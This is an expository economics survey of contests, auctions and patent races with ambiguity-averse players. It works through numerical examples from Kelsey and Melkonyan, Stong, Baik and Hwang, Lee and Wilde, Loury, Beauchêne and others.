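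The upper limit on the number of players disappears if the bounds on a rival's effort shrink along with the Nash effort. Suppose each player thinks a rival may spend as little as a quarter of the Nash effort or as much as four times it. Full optimists then overspend whenever there are more than three players. The highest α that still produces overspending rises from 0.46 with 5 players to 0.72 with 16. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris find that overconfident players also overspend in large fields. More competitors therefore seem to make optimism more expensive.

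None of this applies to a player who follows the maxmin rule. In a contest between equals, the worst case puts such a player behind a rival it had thought equal, or further behind than it already was. Its effort is below the Nash level whenever the upper bound on the rival's effort is above that level. In the earlier example, where the rival might spend 4 or 25, the maxmin player spent 25, more than the Bayesian, but that Bayesian thought a weak rival was as likely as an equal one. Here the comparison is with a player who correctly expects an equal rival, and fear can only lower effort below that player's.

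### When more pessimism raises effort

In the two-player table above, every player with doubts spends less than the Nash level of 25, but pessimists spend more than optimists.

Raising α moves weight from the best case to the worst. Effort goes up if the next unit is worth more in the worst case, and this depends on which of the two is closer to an even contest. If the others spend L in the best case and H in the worst, the next unit is worth more in the worst case when the player's own effort is above √(LH). Kelsey and Melkonyan express the condition in terms of the bounds, where x* is the equilibrium effort:

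x* > (n−1)√(x̲x̄)

With two players and bounds of 1 and 36, the right-hand side is 6. Even full optimists spend 9, so more pessimism raises effort at every level of α.

The condition is much harder to meet with more players, because the right-hand side grows with the number of rivals while no player spends more than a quarter of the prize. In the five-player example with a prize of 10, effort would have to exceed 12.6, which is more than the prize. With five players, a prize of 100 and an upper bound of 100, the condition could hold only if the lower bound were below 0.4, meaning that players thought it possible that their rivals would hardly compete. Kelsey and Melkonyan list the changes that eventually make pessimism lower effort: a smaller prize, more players, a higher lower bound or a higher upper bound.

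### Players with different attitudes

Suppose two equal players compete for 100, each can spend between 5 and 100, and only one has any doubt. Without doubt, each would spend 25 and earn 25. If the doubtful player's δ and α are both one half, it spends 19.8 and earns 24.7. Its confident rival spends 24.7, slightly less than before because it can stay ahead with less effort, and earns 30.8. Kelsey and Melkonyan prove that, for small changes from a symmetric contest, an increase in one player's doubt lowers both efforts, the doubtful player's by more, and benefits its rival.

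They state the same result for pessimism, but it holds only when the condition for pessimism to raise effort is not met. For example, two full optimists with δ at one half and bounds of 1 and 36 each choose an effort of 15.4. If one of them becomes a full pessimist, its effort rises to 23.8 and the other's falls to 14.8. The pessimist gains the lead because it no longer assumes that a small effort is enough.

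Kelsey and Melkonyan also calculate efforts in a five-player contest that mixes optimists and pessimists. The prize is 50, so the Nash effort is 8. Everyone has a δ of 0.3, and α is 0.7 for pessimists and 0.3 for optimists. Whatever the mix, the pessimists spend less than 8 and the optimists spend more. Replacing an optimist with a pessimist makes both kinds of player spend more, because each player then faces less effort from the others and is less far behind. Experimenters find that people's efforts in the same contest vary widely, and a mix of attitudes would produce some of that spread.

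*Contests with Ambiguous Prizes* (Deck, Hathaway and colleagues, 2025) models players who doubt the value of the prize instead of the rival's effort. Each player takes the rival's attitude to ambiguity into account. Doubt about the prize has a direct effect on effort and an indirect effect in the opposite direction, so a player's own attitude to ambiguity isn't enough to predict its effort.

### Where the bounds come from

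When δ and α are both 1, the best guess drops out, and each player makes its best reply to rivals who all spend the upper bound:

x* = √((n−1)Vx̄) − (n−1)x̄

If the lower bound is higher than this, the player spends the lower bound. In both of Kelsey and Melkonyan's numerical examples, the formula gives zero or less, so worst-case players spend the least the model allows, 0.5 in one and 5 in the other. They fear rivals who spend 20 or 100, depending on the example, even though every rival spends the minimum. This fear persists in equilibrium because a player with a δ of 1 gives no weight to its own accurate forecast.

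The results therefore depend heavily on the bounds, which the model assumes. Kelsey and Melkonyan mainly interpret them as the players' beliefs about what rivals might do, though they also mention spending caps and public campaign funds. The overspending result is sensitive to the lower bound. With five players and a prize of 10, the lower bound of 0.5 is close to the value that makes overspending easiest. If players think that rivals might spend as little as 0.1, even full optimists don't overspend, because in their best case they are likely to win without spending more. Kelsey and Melkonyan suggest asking experimental subjects what they expect their rivals to spend, which would replace the assumption with data.

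The upper bound matters more for pessimists. In the first example it is twice the prize, but a rival who cares only about its payoff never spends more than a quarter of the prize. If the players trust each other to stay within that limit, the worst case in a two-player contest for 100 is a rival who spends 25, which is also the Nash effort, so pessimism has no effect. With more players, pessimism still lowers effort. Complete pessimists spend 20.7 instead of 22.2 with three players, 11.6 instead of 18.8 with four, and as little as they can with five.

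A player might fear a higher effort because the rival could be stronger than it looks, but Kelsey and Melkonyan's players know each other's prizes. If the fear came from hidden strength, a player could reasonably fear only efforts that some possible rival would choose. A player who fears an effort of 36 replies with 24, and a rival would choose 36 against 24 only if it valued the prize at 150. A player who fears 81 replies with 9, and a rival would choose 81 against 9 only if it valued the prize at 900. The feared effort would also change with the player's own effort, whereas in Kelsey and Melkonyan's model it stays at the upper bound whatever the player does.

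## Unknown rival strength when the highest effort wins

*Ambiguity aversion in the all‐pay auction and war of attrition* (Stong, 2018) studies maxmin players who are unsure of their rival's type, whereas Kelsey and Melkonyan's players are unsure what their rivals will do.

Stong's example is lobbying over state pensions. Estimates of the American states' unfunded pension liabilities in 2012 ran from $730 billion to $4.4 trillion, and lobbies also had to guess voters' mood and how far the law lets a state change its pension system. A lobby would therefore struggle to settle on one probability distribution for how hard its opponents are willing to fight.

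In both of Stong's contests, the player willing to spend the most effort wins, so a small lead is enough to take the whole prize. Economists treat both as auctions and call the effort a bid. In an all-pay auction, such as a lawsuit or a research contest, everyone spends their full bid, including the losers. In a war of attrition, such as a strike, the players keep spending effort until one quits, so the winner spends only as much as the loser.

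Suppose each of two players has a type v, the value between 0 and 1 that it puts on the prize. This also covers differences in cost, because a player with a value of 1 who finds effort twice as costly bids like a player with a value of one half. Let F(t) be the probability that the rival's value is below t, and let F_min(t) be the lowest such probability under any prior in a maxmin player's set.

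### The all-pay auction

Suppose bids rise with type. A player with value v who bids as much as type z, an amount b(z), beats every rival whose value is below z. The bid is lost either way, so a prior can affect the player's payoff only through the chance of winning, and the worst prior is the one that makes this chance smallest. The worst-case payoff is

v · F_min(z) − b(z)

In equilibrium, the player can't gain by bidding like any other type, so this payoff must be highest at z = v. Bidding like a slightly higher type raises the feared chance of winning at a rate of f_min(v), the density of F_min, which is worth v · f_min(v) to the player. It also raises the cost at a rate of b′(v). The two must be equal, and adding up from the weakest type gives

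b(v) = ∫₀ᵛ t · f_min(t) dt

A Bayesian's bid has the same form, with the density of their single prior in place of f_min. The maxmin player therefore bids like a Bayesian who believes F_min, even if F_min isn't in the set of priors because different priors give the lowest probability at different points.

For example, suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so F(t) = t, and a Bayesian player knows this. A maxmin player also considers distributions with stronger rivals, and the least favourable of these is F_min(t) = t². Under t², the chance that the rival's value is below one half is 25% instead of 50%. The Bayesian bids v²/2 and the maxmin player bids 2v³/3, which is lower when v is below 3/4 and higher when v is above it. The maxmin player bids 0.083 instead of 0.125 at a value of 0.5, and 0.486 instead of 0.405 at a value of 0.9.

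Stong proves this pattern for the all-pay auction in general: more ambiguity makes weak types bid less and strong types bid more. Raising a bid helps only if it overtakes a rival. Under the worst-case prior, rivals are unlikely to have low values, so a weak player who bids slightly more barely improves its chance of winning. Rivals are more likely to have values near the top, so a strong player gains more by raising its bid. The strongest type bids the average value of a rival under the worst-case prior, which is 0.67 in the example instead of 0.5.

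Bids still rise with type under ambiguity, so the player with the higher value still wins. Ambiguity changes only how much the players spend. In the example, weak players are better off. A player with a value of 0.5 wins half the time with or without ambiguity, but its true expected payoff rises from 0.125 to 0.167 because it bids less. The strongest type's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

### Average effort rises and then falls

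To see what happens as doubt grows, let F_min(t) = tᵃ, where a = 1 means no ambiguity and a larger a means that the player considers stronger rivals possible. The bid is then a/(a+1) · vᵃ⁺¹, and when values are in fact spread evenly, a player spends on average

a/((a+1)(a+2))

Average spending is 0.167 at a = 1, peaks at about 0.172 near a = 1.41, returns to 0.167 at a = 2 and falls to 0.150 at a = 3. Mild doubt raises total effort slightly because strong players add more effort than weak ones cut. As a grows further, the worst-case prior puts nearly all rivals close to the top, and more types conclude that they can't win. At a = 10, average spending is 0.076.

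The group of strong types that bid more can also be tiny. In one kind of set of priors that Baik and Hwang (2021) consider in *Auction design with ambiguity*, each prior puts weight 1−η on a reference distribution and η on any other distribution over the same values. The worst case puts all of η on rivals with the highest possible value. Their formula, which agrees with Stong's, then cuts the bid of every type below the top by the fraction η. With uniformly distributed values and an η of one quarter, bids fall from v²/2 to 0.375v².

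Taken literally, that formula leaves a gap between the strongest type's bid and everyone else's, and a strong player could bid inside the gap and win for certain. The gap closes if the rivals the player fears have values spread over a narrow band. Suppose the player thinks there may be up to an extra one-quarter chance that the rival's value is between 0.99 and 1. Every type up to 0.99 then bids a quarter less than a Bayesian would, and bids rise from 0.37 to 0.62 within the band. Stong's result still holds here, but only players with values above about 0.995 bid more than a Bayesian would.

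### The war of attrition

In a war of attrition, a bid is the amount of spending at which the player will quit. Consider a player who has stayed in as long as type v would. Since the rival is still there, its value must be above v. The rate at which such a rival quits, as the contest moves on to slightly higher types, is f(v)/(1−F(v)), which is the density of rivals at v divided by the share of rivals who are still in. Staying a little longer gains v if the rival quits and costs b′(v). In equilibrium, the two balance for type v:

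b′(v) = v · f(v)/(1−F(v))

The worst case for a maxmin player is again a strong rival. A weak rival quits early, so the player wins with little effort. Winning against a somewhat stronger rival takes more effort, and a rival stronger than the player takes the prize after the player has exerted effort up to its limit. If the set of priors contains F_min, then F_min is therefore the worst prior at every bid, and the maxmin player uses it in the formula.

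In the earlier example, the Bayesian's bid is −ln(1−v) − v and the maxmin player's is ln((1+v)/(1−v)) − 2v.

| Player's value | All-pay, Bayesian | All-pay, maxmin | War of attrition, Bayesian | War of attrition, maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.193 | 0.099 |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.636 | 0.446 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.486 | 1.403 | 1.144 |

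A player with a value of 0.9 is willing to spend more than the prize is worth to it. This is rational because the player cannot recover its earlier spending, so at each moment it compares only the spending needed to stay a little longer with the chance that the rival is about to quit.

In the war of attrition, every type bids less under the worst-case belief. Under t², the rival's quitting rate is 2v/(1−v²), which is below the Bayesian's 1/(1−v) at every v, so the player expects a more stubborn rival and has less reason to wait. In the all-pay auction, the higher chance of facing a strong rival gave a strong player a reason to bid more. Here it also means that more rival types are still in the contest at any point, so each step removes a smaller share of them.

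Stong claims only that ambiguity can lower the bids of all types, and is right not to claim that it always does. Suppose players are sure that half of all rivals have values below one half, but think these values may be bunched towards one half. For instance, let F_min(t) be 2t² below one half and t above it. A player then expects few rivals to quit early and many to quit near the point where a rival with a value of one half would. A player with a value of 0.5 stays until it has spent 0.246, compared with 0.193 for a Bayesian, and all other types above about 0.41 also bid more.

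That calculation assumes that players fix their limits in advance, but in a war of attrition a player learns about its rival as the contest continues. *Robust Bidding and Revenue in Descending Price Auctions* (Auster and Kellner, 2019) studies this kind of learning in a Dutch auction, where the price starts high and falls until a bidder stops it and pays. A Bayesian bidder stops at the price it would bid in a first-price sealed-bid auction. A maxmin bidder updates each prior in its set by Bayes' rule as the price falls, then acts on whichever updated prior makes the rival most likely to stop the auction next. It therefore stops at a higher price than it would bid in the sealed-bid auction. The two auctions give the same result if one prior is the worst at every stage, as t² would be in the example.

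Auster and Kellner's bidders also anticipate that their preferences will change, and they discard any plan they won't want to carry out later. The same reasoning seems to carry over to the war of attrition, but there the player fears that the rival is not about to quit, and so would use the prior with the lowest quitting rate at each moment. In the example with bunched rivals, if the set of priors also includes the uniform distribution, no type then bids more than the Bayesian. Learning along the way would thus raise bids in the Dutch auction and lower them in the war of attrition.

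### When only the winner pays

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, and the losers pay nothing. The worst-case payoff from bidding like type z is

(v − b(z)) · F_min(z)

*Sealed bid auctions with uncertainty averse bidders* (Lo, 1998) derives the unique equilibrium for maxmin bidders. When values are uniformly distributed, a Bayesian with value v bids v/2. A maxmin bidder with F_min(t) = tᵃ bids av/(a+1), which is 2v/3 when a = 2, so every type bids more as ambiguity, and with it a, increases.

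Pessimism about rivals works differently in a first-price auction because only the winner pays. A bidder who thinks winning is less likely therefore expects a small increase in the bid to cost less. The bid depends on how fast the chance of winning rises in proportion to its level. Under F(t) = t, a 1% higher type has a 1% higher chance of winning, and under F(t) = t² it has about a 2% higher chance. In an all-pay auction, the bidder pays for the increase whether they win or lose, so pessimism changes only the expected gain.

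*Empirical Relevance of Ambiguity in First Price Auction Models* (2015) points out that ambiguity does not change first-price bids if it multiplies every chance of winning by the same factor. In the earlier case, where the player feared a rival with a value between 0.99 and 1, types below that band would bid exactly what a Bayesian bids in a first-price auction. In the all-pay auction, the same fear lowered their bids by a quarter.

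In *Ambiguity Aversion in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Salo and Weber (1995) proposed that ambiguity aversion could explain high bids in laboratory auctions. But in *Sealed Bid Auctions with Ambiguity*, Chen, Katuščák and Ozdenoren (2005) found that subjects bid less in first-price auctions when they didn't know the distribution of values.

### A graded alternative to maxmin

The maxmin rule takes no account of how plausible the player finds each prior. In the smooth ambiguity model, the player also puts weights on the priors. It works out its expected payoff under each prior, passes these payoffs through a function φ that flattens out as payoffs rise, and averages the results:

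Σ μ(P) · φ(E_P[payoff])

Here μ(P) is the weight on prior P. Because φ flattens out, a loss under one prior counts for more than an equal gain under another. If φ is linear, the player is a Bayesian who averages the priors. As φ bends more sharply, the lowest payoff counts for more, and the limit is maxmin.

Ma and Riedel (2026), in *First-price Sealed-bid Auctions with Smoothly Ambiguity-Averse Bidders*, find that first-price bids rise with ambiguity aversion and approach the maxmin level. These bids stay between those of a Bayesian who believes the least competitive prior and a Bayesian who believes the most competitive one.

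Ma and Riedel give explicit bids for a family of φ in which multiplying all payoffs by the same number never changes the player's choice. For example, suppose a player gives equal weight to the priors t and t², and φ is the logarithm. Averaging the logarithms of (v−b)·t and (v−b)·t² gives the logarithm of (v−b)·t^1.5, so the player bids 0.6v, as a Bayesian with the prior t^1.5 would. The bids below are for a player with a value of 1. The coefficient measures how sharply φ bends and equals 1 for the logarithm.

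| Player's attitude | Bid at a value of 1 |
|---|---|
| Bayesian, certain of t | 0.500 |
| Smooth model, coefficient 0 | 0.583 |
| Coefficient 1 | 0.600 |
| Coefficient 2 | 0.614 |
| Coefficient 10 | 0.648 |
| Maxmin | 0.667 |

The calculation works because the factor (v−b) is the same under both priors and cancels. In an all-pay auction, the player pays the bid whether or not they win, so this step doesn't work there.

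Ma and Riedel also compare the first-price auction with the second-price auction, in which the winner pays the loser's bid. In a second-price auction, bidding one's own value is best whatever one believes about rivals, so ambiguity doesn't affect bids. They find that a first-price auction raises more revenue than a second-price auction when competition is weak and less when it is strong, so its revenue varies less. In the example with the logarithm, the seller expects 0.40 from a first-price auction and 0.33 from a second-price auction if values follow t, compared with 0.48 and 0.53 if they follow t².

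If the seller averages over the two priors, the second-price auction brings in 0.433. The first-price auction brings in 0.420 when bidders have an ambiguity-aversion coefficient of 0 and 0.440 when the coefficient is 1. This agrees with Ma and Riedel's general result that the second-price auction brings in more than the first-price auction when bidders are neutral about ambiguity and less when they are averse enough.

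### Which contest makes players spend most

When players are Bayesian and have independent types, first-price auctions, second-price auctions, all-pay auctions and wars of attrition all produce the same expected spending. Stong shows that spending differs across these formats when players are ambiguity averse. Maxmin players spend less in an all-pay auction than in a first-price auction, and still less in a war of attrition. Under an additional condition, they also spend less in a war of attrition than in a second-price auction.

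For every type, the all-pay bid equals the first-price bid multiplied by F_min(v), the player's probability of winning under its worst-case belief. In the example, 2v³/3 is 2v/3 times v². Under this belief, the player therefore expects to pay the same amount in both auctions. It pays exactly that amount in the all-pay auction, but in the first-price auction it pays only when it wins, which happens with the true probability F(v). Since it wins more often than it feared, its average payment is higher in the first-price auction.

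The table gives one player's average spending when values are in fact spread evenly. The last column is for an all-pay auction in which the organiser refunds the winner's bid, and its figures are net of the refund.

| Worst-case distribution | First-price | Second-price | All-pay | War of attrition | All-pay, winner refunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t (no ambiguity) | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
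| t^1.41 | 0.195 | 0.167 | 0.172 | 0.137 | 0.128 |
| t² | 0.222 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.106 | 0.093 |
| t³ | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.150 | 0.073 | 0.060 |

The all-pay auction raises a little more revenue than the second-price auction under mild ambiguity but less when a is above 2. Lo found a special case in which the first-price auction is better than the second-price auction for everyone involved, but Stong reports that Bodoh-Creed later showed there is no general revenue ranking of the two. The ranking of the first-price and all-pay auctions holds under general conditions, but rankings involving the war of attrition need further assumptions.

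These rankings also assume that the players' types are independent. Krishna and Morgan (1997) drop this assumption for Bayesian players. They find that, under their conditions, the war of attrition raises more revenue than any other known sealed-bid auction when a high signal for one player makes a high signal for the other more likely. Whether players spend more in a war of attrition than in an all-pay auction therefore depends on how their strengths are related as well as on their attitude to ambiguity.

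### Designing a contest for maxmin players

Baik and Hwang ask which contest rules an organiser should choose if the contestants follow the maxmin rule and the organiser doesn't. The organiser trusts a single reference distribution, and each contestant considers every distribution within a certain statistical distance of it.

The effect of ambiguity about rivals' strength depends on the gap between a contestant's payoff from winning and its payoff from losing. In a first-price auction the gap is v − b, where v is the value of the prize and b is the contestant's bid, because only the winner pays. In an all-pay auction it is v, because a contestant pays its bid whether it wins or loses. In a war of attrition it is more than v, because a contestant pays its full bid if it loses but less than that if it wins.

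A contestant rates their own chance of winning lower than the organiser does. The contestant therefore values a payment to losers at more than the organiser expects it to cost, and a payment to winners at less. The organiser can collect more by shifting money from winners to losers, which narrows the gap between their payoffs. Closing that gap completely gives the scheme that Bose and colleagues found best, which pays losers enough to make them as well off as if they had won. Baik and Hwang note that sellers rarely use it.

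Among rules that pay losers nothing and always give the prize to the contestant with the highest value, the first-price auction raises the most. Among rules under which the winner never pays more than the loser, as is typical of contests with sunk effort, the all-pay auction raises the most.

The war of attrition also does worse because its winner's payment depends on the rival's bid, and a maxmin contestant dislikes this variation. Baik and Hwang prove that replacing a varying payment with its average, taken separately over winning and losing, never makes such a contestant worse off, so the organiser can then charge more.

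Refunds to winners widen the gap, so they reduce what the organiser collects. Governments still use them, and Baik and Hwang mention American tax credits for research and a Canadian rule that can repay up to 25% of a candidate's election expenses if the candidate gets 5% of the vote. Their result concerns payments net of the refund, but a refund makes individual contestants bid higher. In the example with t², a player with a value of 0.75 bids 0.64 if winners get their money back and 0.28 if they don't. An organiser who cares about total effort and doesn't have to pay the refund could still want one.

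Baik and Hwang also study the organiser's choice of minimum bid when contestants give a weight of η to the worst possible rivals. If values are uniformly distributed, the organiser does best to exclude contestants with values below one half, whether or not they are ambiguity-averse. This requires a minimum bid of (1−η)/4. A Bayesian contestant with a value of one half would bid up to 0.25 to enter, because there is a 50% chance that its rival stays out and it wins. If η is one quarter, an ambiguity-averse contestant with the same value puts that chance at 37.5% and enters only if the minimum is 0.1875 or less.

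## Investment speed in races to be first

In an all-pay auction, the highest effort always wins, but in a research race a laboratory can spend less than its rival and still make the discovery first. Economists therefore treat research spending as buying speed, meaning a higher chance of success per unit of time. A player who fears a fast rival may invest in more speed or less. In the simplest races, this depends on whether the players pay as they go or all at the start.

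### The memoryless race

Suppose two developers compete for a patent worth W to the first to succeed and nothing to the other. Each developer's spending determines its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it succeeds, given that it has not yet done so. A developer with a constant hazard rate of 2 a year takes six months on average to succeed.

In a memoryless race, the hazard rate depends only on current spending, so years of failed work bring a developer no closer to success. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a paper on races in which one firm can get ahead, points out that no firm can do so in a memoryless race, and the players compete hard until someone succeeds.

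Castañeda Sabido's *R & D Investment in Strategic Settings* (1994) distinguishes technical uncertainty (when a project will succeed) from market uncertainty (what rivals are doing). The standard race has only technical uncertainty, because each player knows the other's hazard rate. In a race with ambiguity about the rival, the rival's hazard rate could lie anywhere in a range, and the player considers every probability distribution over that range. The fastest rival is the worst case at any speed worth choosing, just as the highest rival effort is in the lottery contest. A maxmin player therefore chooses its speed as if the rival were certain to have the highest hazard rate in the range.

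In the examples below, the prize W is 10 and a hazard rate of s costs s², so doubling one's speed quadruples the cost. The discount rate r, which makes a later prize worth less, is 0.1 a year. Raising r affects the player in the same way as raising the rival's hazard rate h, so the formulas use only the sum k = r + h.

### Paying while the race lasts

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, study players who pay a flow of costs that stops as soon as anyone succeeds. Researchers' salaries are a cost of this kind. The payoff from choosing a speed of s is

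(Ws − s²)/(s + k)

and the best reply is

s = −k + √(k² + Wk)

For a prize of 10, the best reply is a speed of 1.79 when k is 0.5, 2.32 when k is 1, and 2.90 when k is 2. It keeps rising towards 5 as the rival gets faster.

Winning brings a player W but ends the race, which has some value V to the player. The best speed is (W − V)/2, a rule that Doraszelski (2008) derives in a more general form in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*. V is high against a slow rival because the player will probably get the prize eventually and can save money by taking its time. V falls from 5.37 when k is 1 to 3.03 when k is 4, so the player has more to gain from succeeding now and invests faster.

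Worst-case beliefs therefore make players invest faster in this race. Suppose the rival's hazard rate may be 0.9 or 3.9. A Bayesian who thinks the two rates equally likely and must choose one speed for the whole race chooses 2.76, while the maxmin player chooses 3.48.

A Bayesian who can change speed during the race is never faster than the maxmin player either. The Bayesian can always copy the maxmin player's speed and get at least that player's worst-case payoff, so its V is at least as high. It also slows down over time, because the longer the rival goes without succeeding, the more likely the rival is to be slow. The maxmin player can never rule out the fast rival, so its speed stays at 3.48.

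Players earn less by competing than by colluding, and less still when both fear a faster rival. Two identical players who know each other's speed each choose an investment speed of 3.37 in equilibrium and earn 3.27. If each fears that the other may be up to twice as fast as it really is, they choose 4.01 and earn 2.96. If they colluded, they could each choose 0.66 and earn 4.34.

Lee and Wilde also include a fixed cost of entering the race, and worst-case beliefs make players less willing to enter. If entry costs 4, the Bayesian in the example enters because it expects to earn about 4.1 from the race, while the maxmin player expects 3.03 and stays out. A race among maxmin players may thus be faster but have fewer players.

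### When losing also pays

The loser of a patent race often gets something, because it can imitate the winner. Doraszelski finds that a faster rival makes a player speed up if losing pays less than V, the value of continuing the race, and slow down if losing pays more. In one of his examples, the loser gets nothing, and each firm chooses a hazard rate of 0.167, about twice the 0.085 that would be best for the two together. In another, the loser can copy the discovery immediately for free, so each firm leaves more of the work to the other and chooses 0.073, below the 0.129 that would be best for the two together.

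When imitation is easy, a player wants its rival to succeed, so its worst case is the slowest rival. Suppose that losing pays 9 in the earlier example, where winning pays 10. The best reply is 0.70 to a rival with a hazard rate of 0.9 and 0.57 to a rival with a hazard rate of 3.9. A maxmin player plans against the slower rival and chooses 0.70, while a Bayesian chooses something in between. As long as players pay while the race lasts, worst-case beliefs about the rival's speed always lower V, which makes a player faster whether losing is good or bad.

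### Paying at the start

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, had earlier analysed players who pay for their speed in a single sum at the start. Castañeda Sabido describes this as the case of a technology with mainly fixed costs, such as a laboratory that a firm has to build before it can begin. The payoff becomes

W · s/(s + k) − s²

and the best reply is the s that solves 2s(s + k)² = Wk.

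| k (discount rate plus rival's hazard rate) | Best reply, costs stop when someone wins | Best reply, costs sunk at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 2.32 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 2.90 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 3.48 | 0.85 |

With sunk costs, the best reply rises and then falls as rivals get faster, as it does in the lottery contest. The payoff has the same form as in a lottery contest, with the discount rate entering like the hazard rate of an extra rival. Under Loury's condition, a player responds to faster rivals by investing more as long as its own hazard rate is above the sum of the rivals' hazard rates and the discount rate. In the example, the switch comes when k is about 1.12.

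The two races differ because a fast rival saves the player money only when the player pays costs as the race goes on. If the rival is likely to finish within a month, the player expects to pay high salaries for a month at most. A player who has to build a laboratory first pays its whole cost even if the rival finishes the next day.

The table below compares a maxmin player with a Bayesian who considers both possible rivals equally likely and picks one speed.

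| Rival's hazard rate may be | Flow costs, Bayesian | Flow costs, maxmin | Sunk costs, Bayesian | Sunk costs, maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 1.74 | 2.32 | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 or 3.9 | 2.76 | 3.48 | 1.01 | 0.85 |

If both possible rivals are slow, the worst-case belief about which one the player faces raises investment in races with flow costs and in races with sunk costs. If one of them is very fast, the same belief makes the player invest about a quarter faster under flow costs and about a sixth slower under sunk costs.

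In Loury's equilibrium, identical players would always respond to a slightly faster rival by investing less, because each one's hazard rate is below the other's plus the discount rate. When they know each other's speed, each chooses 1.12 and earns 3.54. If each fears that the other may be up to twice as fast, each chooses 1.05 and earns 3.68, so the fear leaves both better off. Adding firms is known to produce the same contrast, lowering each firm's investment in Loury's race and raising it in Lee and Wilde's.

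Most projects involve both upfront and ongoing costs. A drug company has to equip a laboratory and then pay its staff until it or a rival succeeds. The examples suggest that fear of a fast rival would make such a company spend less on equipment and hire more people, but confirming this would require a model that includes both choices.

### When past work counts

Memoryless race models are easy to solve, but they leave out what researchers learn from failure. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) lets each firm's past work add to its hazard rate. When its rival's knowledge grows, a firm invests more if its own stock of knowledge is large and less otherwise. If a more knowledgeable rival is always worse for the firm, worst-case beliefs would make an experienced firm invest more and a beginner invest less. In Doraszelski's simulations, these reactions matter less than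 the tendency of a firm to invest less as its own knowledge grows, and the firm behind eventually invests more than the leader.

He gives the sequencing of the human genome as an example of firms not giving up when a rival appears. After Celera Genomics entered the race in 1998, the Human Genome Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sped up its work.

Other models divide the race into stages. If a firm's spending determines exactly when it finishes each stage, the slightest lead makes the other firm drop out at once. In such a race, a maxmin firm that can't rule out being slightly behind would drop out, and if both firms reason this way, both could drop out. When luck also affects finishing times, the firm behind stays in but invests less than the leader.

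### Doubt about the market after the race

In the models so far, the player is unsure of the rival's speed but sure of the prize. In Beauchêne (2019), *Is ambiguity aversion bad for innovation?*, two firms compete in research and then in the product market, and the ambiguity is about how the product market will turn out. The result would therefore apply even if each firm knew the other's research strength perfectly.

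Beauchêne finds that firms are more likely to invest in research when they are more ambiguity averse, and less likely when they are more risk averse. This result holds when innovation steals business, meaning one firm's better product takes profit from the other. In Beauchêne's example, two firms sell products that differ in quality and choose how much to produce.

A firm in a race to innovate has two reasons to invest. The profit incentive is what it gains by innovating when no rival threatens to, and the competitive threat is what it would lose if the rival innovated first. According to Beauchêne, ambiguity aversion makes the competitive threat worse, and risk aversion weakens the profit incentive.

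An example much simpler than Beauchêne's model shows how this can happen. Two firms earn 10 each. If one develops a better product, it will earn 14 and the other 8 when customers care little about the improvement, or it will earn 20 and the other 2 when they care a lot. If both firms invest, each has an even chance of being the one that succeeds.

Suppose a firm expects its rival to invest. If it stays out, it earns 8 if customers care a little and 2 if they care a lot. If it invests, it earns 11 on average before costs in both cases (the average of 14 and 8, or of 20 and 2). A Bayesian firm that thinks the two cases equally likely expects 5 from staying out and will pay up to 6 for the research. A maxmin firm assumes it would earn 2 from staying out and will pay up to 9. Investing protects the firm against its doubt about customers because it might either take business or lose it, just as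 a coin toss protects someone who has to bet on urn B.

Risk aversion has a different effect. A Bayesian firm whose utility is the logarithm of its profit strongly dislikes low profits. It will pay only about 1.8 for the research, because it might still lose the race and find that customers care a lot about the rival's product. Investing removes the doubt about average profit but adds uncertainty about who wins.

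This result depends on business stealing. If a firm kept its 10 even when its rival won, staying out would be safe. The Bayesian firm would then pay up to 3.5 to join the race, and the maxmin firm only up to 2.

Beauchêne's result is weaker for radical innovations. More ambiguity aversion leads firms to pursue more projects, but it can raise investment in incremental projects and lower it in more radical ones. This may be because a radical innovation can ruin the loser in every case, so that only the winner's earnings are uncertain. If the loser in the example always ends up with nothing, the Bayesian firm will pay up to 8.5 and the maxmin firm only 7.

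In the Lee–Wilde race, too, doubt about the market can slow a firm down or speed it up, depending on whether it worries more about what it would gain by winning or what it would lose by being beaten. With a prize of 10 and k = 1, a firm invests at a rate of 2.32. If it fears the prize may be worth only 6, it slows to 1.65. If it is sure of the prize but fears that losing will cost it 5 of its existing profits, it speeds up to 2.94.

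### Firms without a rival

The usual argument that ambiguity discourages innovation considers one firm at a time. Coiculescu, Izhakian and Ravid (2023), in *Innovation Under Ambiguity and Risk*, treat research as buying an option. In their example, a firm can develop a drug that will be worth either 120 or 80 and will cost 100 to produce. The firm shelves the drug if it turns out to be worth 80, so the option is worth 10 if the two values are equally likely.

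Now suppose the chance of the good outcome may be 0.4 or 0.6. The average is still one half, but a moderately ambiguity-averse firm values the option at 9.8. If the chance may be 0.3 or 0.7, the value falls to 9.2. A maxmin firm would value the two options at 8 and 6. More risk, by contrast, raises the option's value. If the drug is worth 130 or 70 with equal probability, the option is worth 15, because the firm gains from the better outcome and shelves the drug in the worse one.

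Coiculescu and colleagues then study American listed companies between 1993 and 2016, using 2,746 companies for research spending and 2,118 for patents. They estimate each company's ambiguity from its share price, using five-minute returns to measure how much the probabilities of different returns vary from day to day. Companies with more ambiguity spend less on research, apply for fewer patents and receive fewer citations to their patents. Companies with more risk spend more on research but have fewer patents and citations. High-tech companies face less ambiguity than others but respond more strongly to it.

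This evidence doesn't directly contradict Beauchêne. Coiculescu and colleagues measure the amount of ambiguity, and they say they can't measure how averse managers are to it. Their measure also reflects investors' doubts about a whole company. They defend it with earlier findings that managers cash in their own share options sooner when ambiguity measured this way is high, which suggests that managers and investors have similar doubts. But the measure combines doubts about the market, the technology and rivals, and these doubts can affect a race in different ways.

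They also considered that rivalry might reverse the effect, since a firm that fears a competitor's entry has reason to invest quickly, and this could outweigh the usual reason to wait for better information. They found that the discouraging effect is stronger on average across their companies. This average could hide the opposite effect among firms in close races. A sharper test would compare companies whose research rivals could take their business with companies that have no such rivals.

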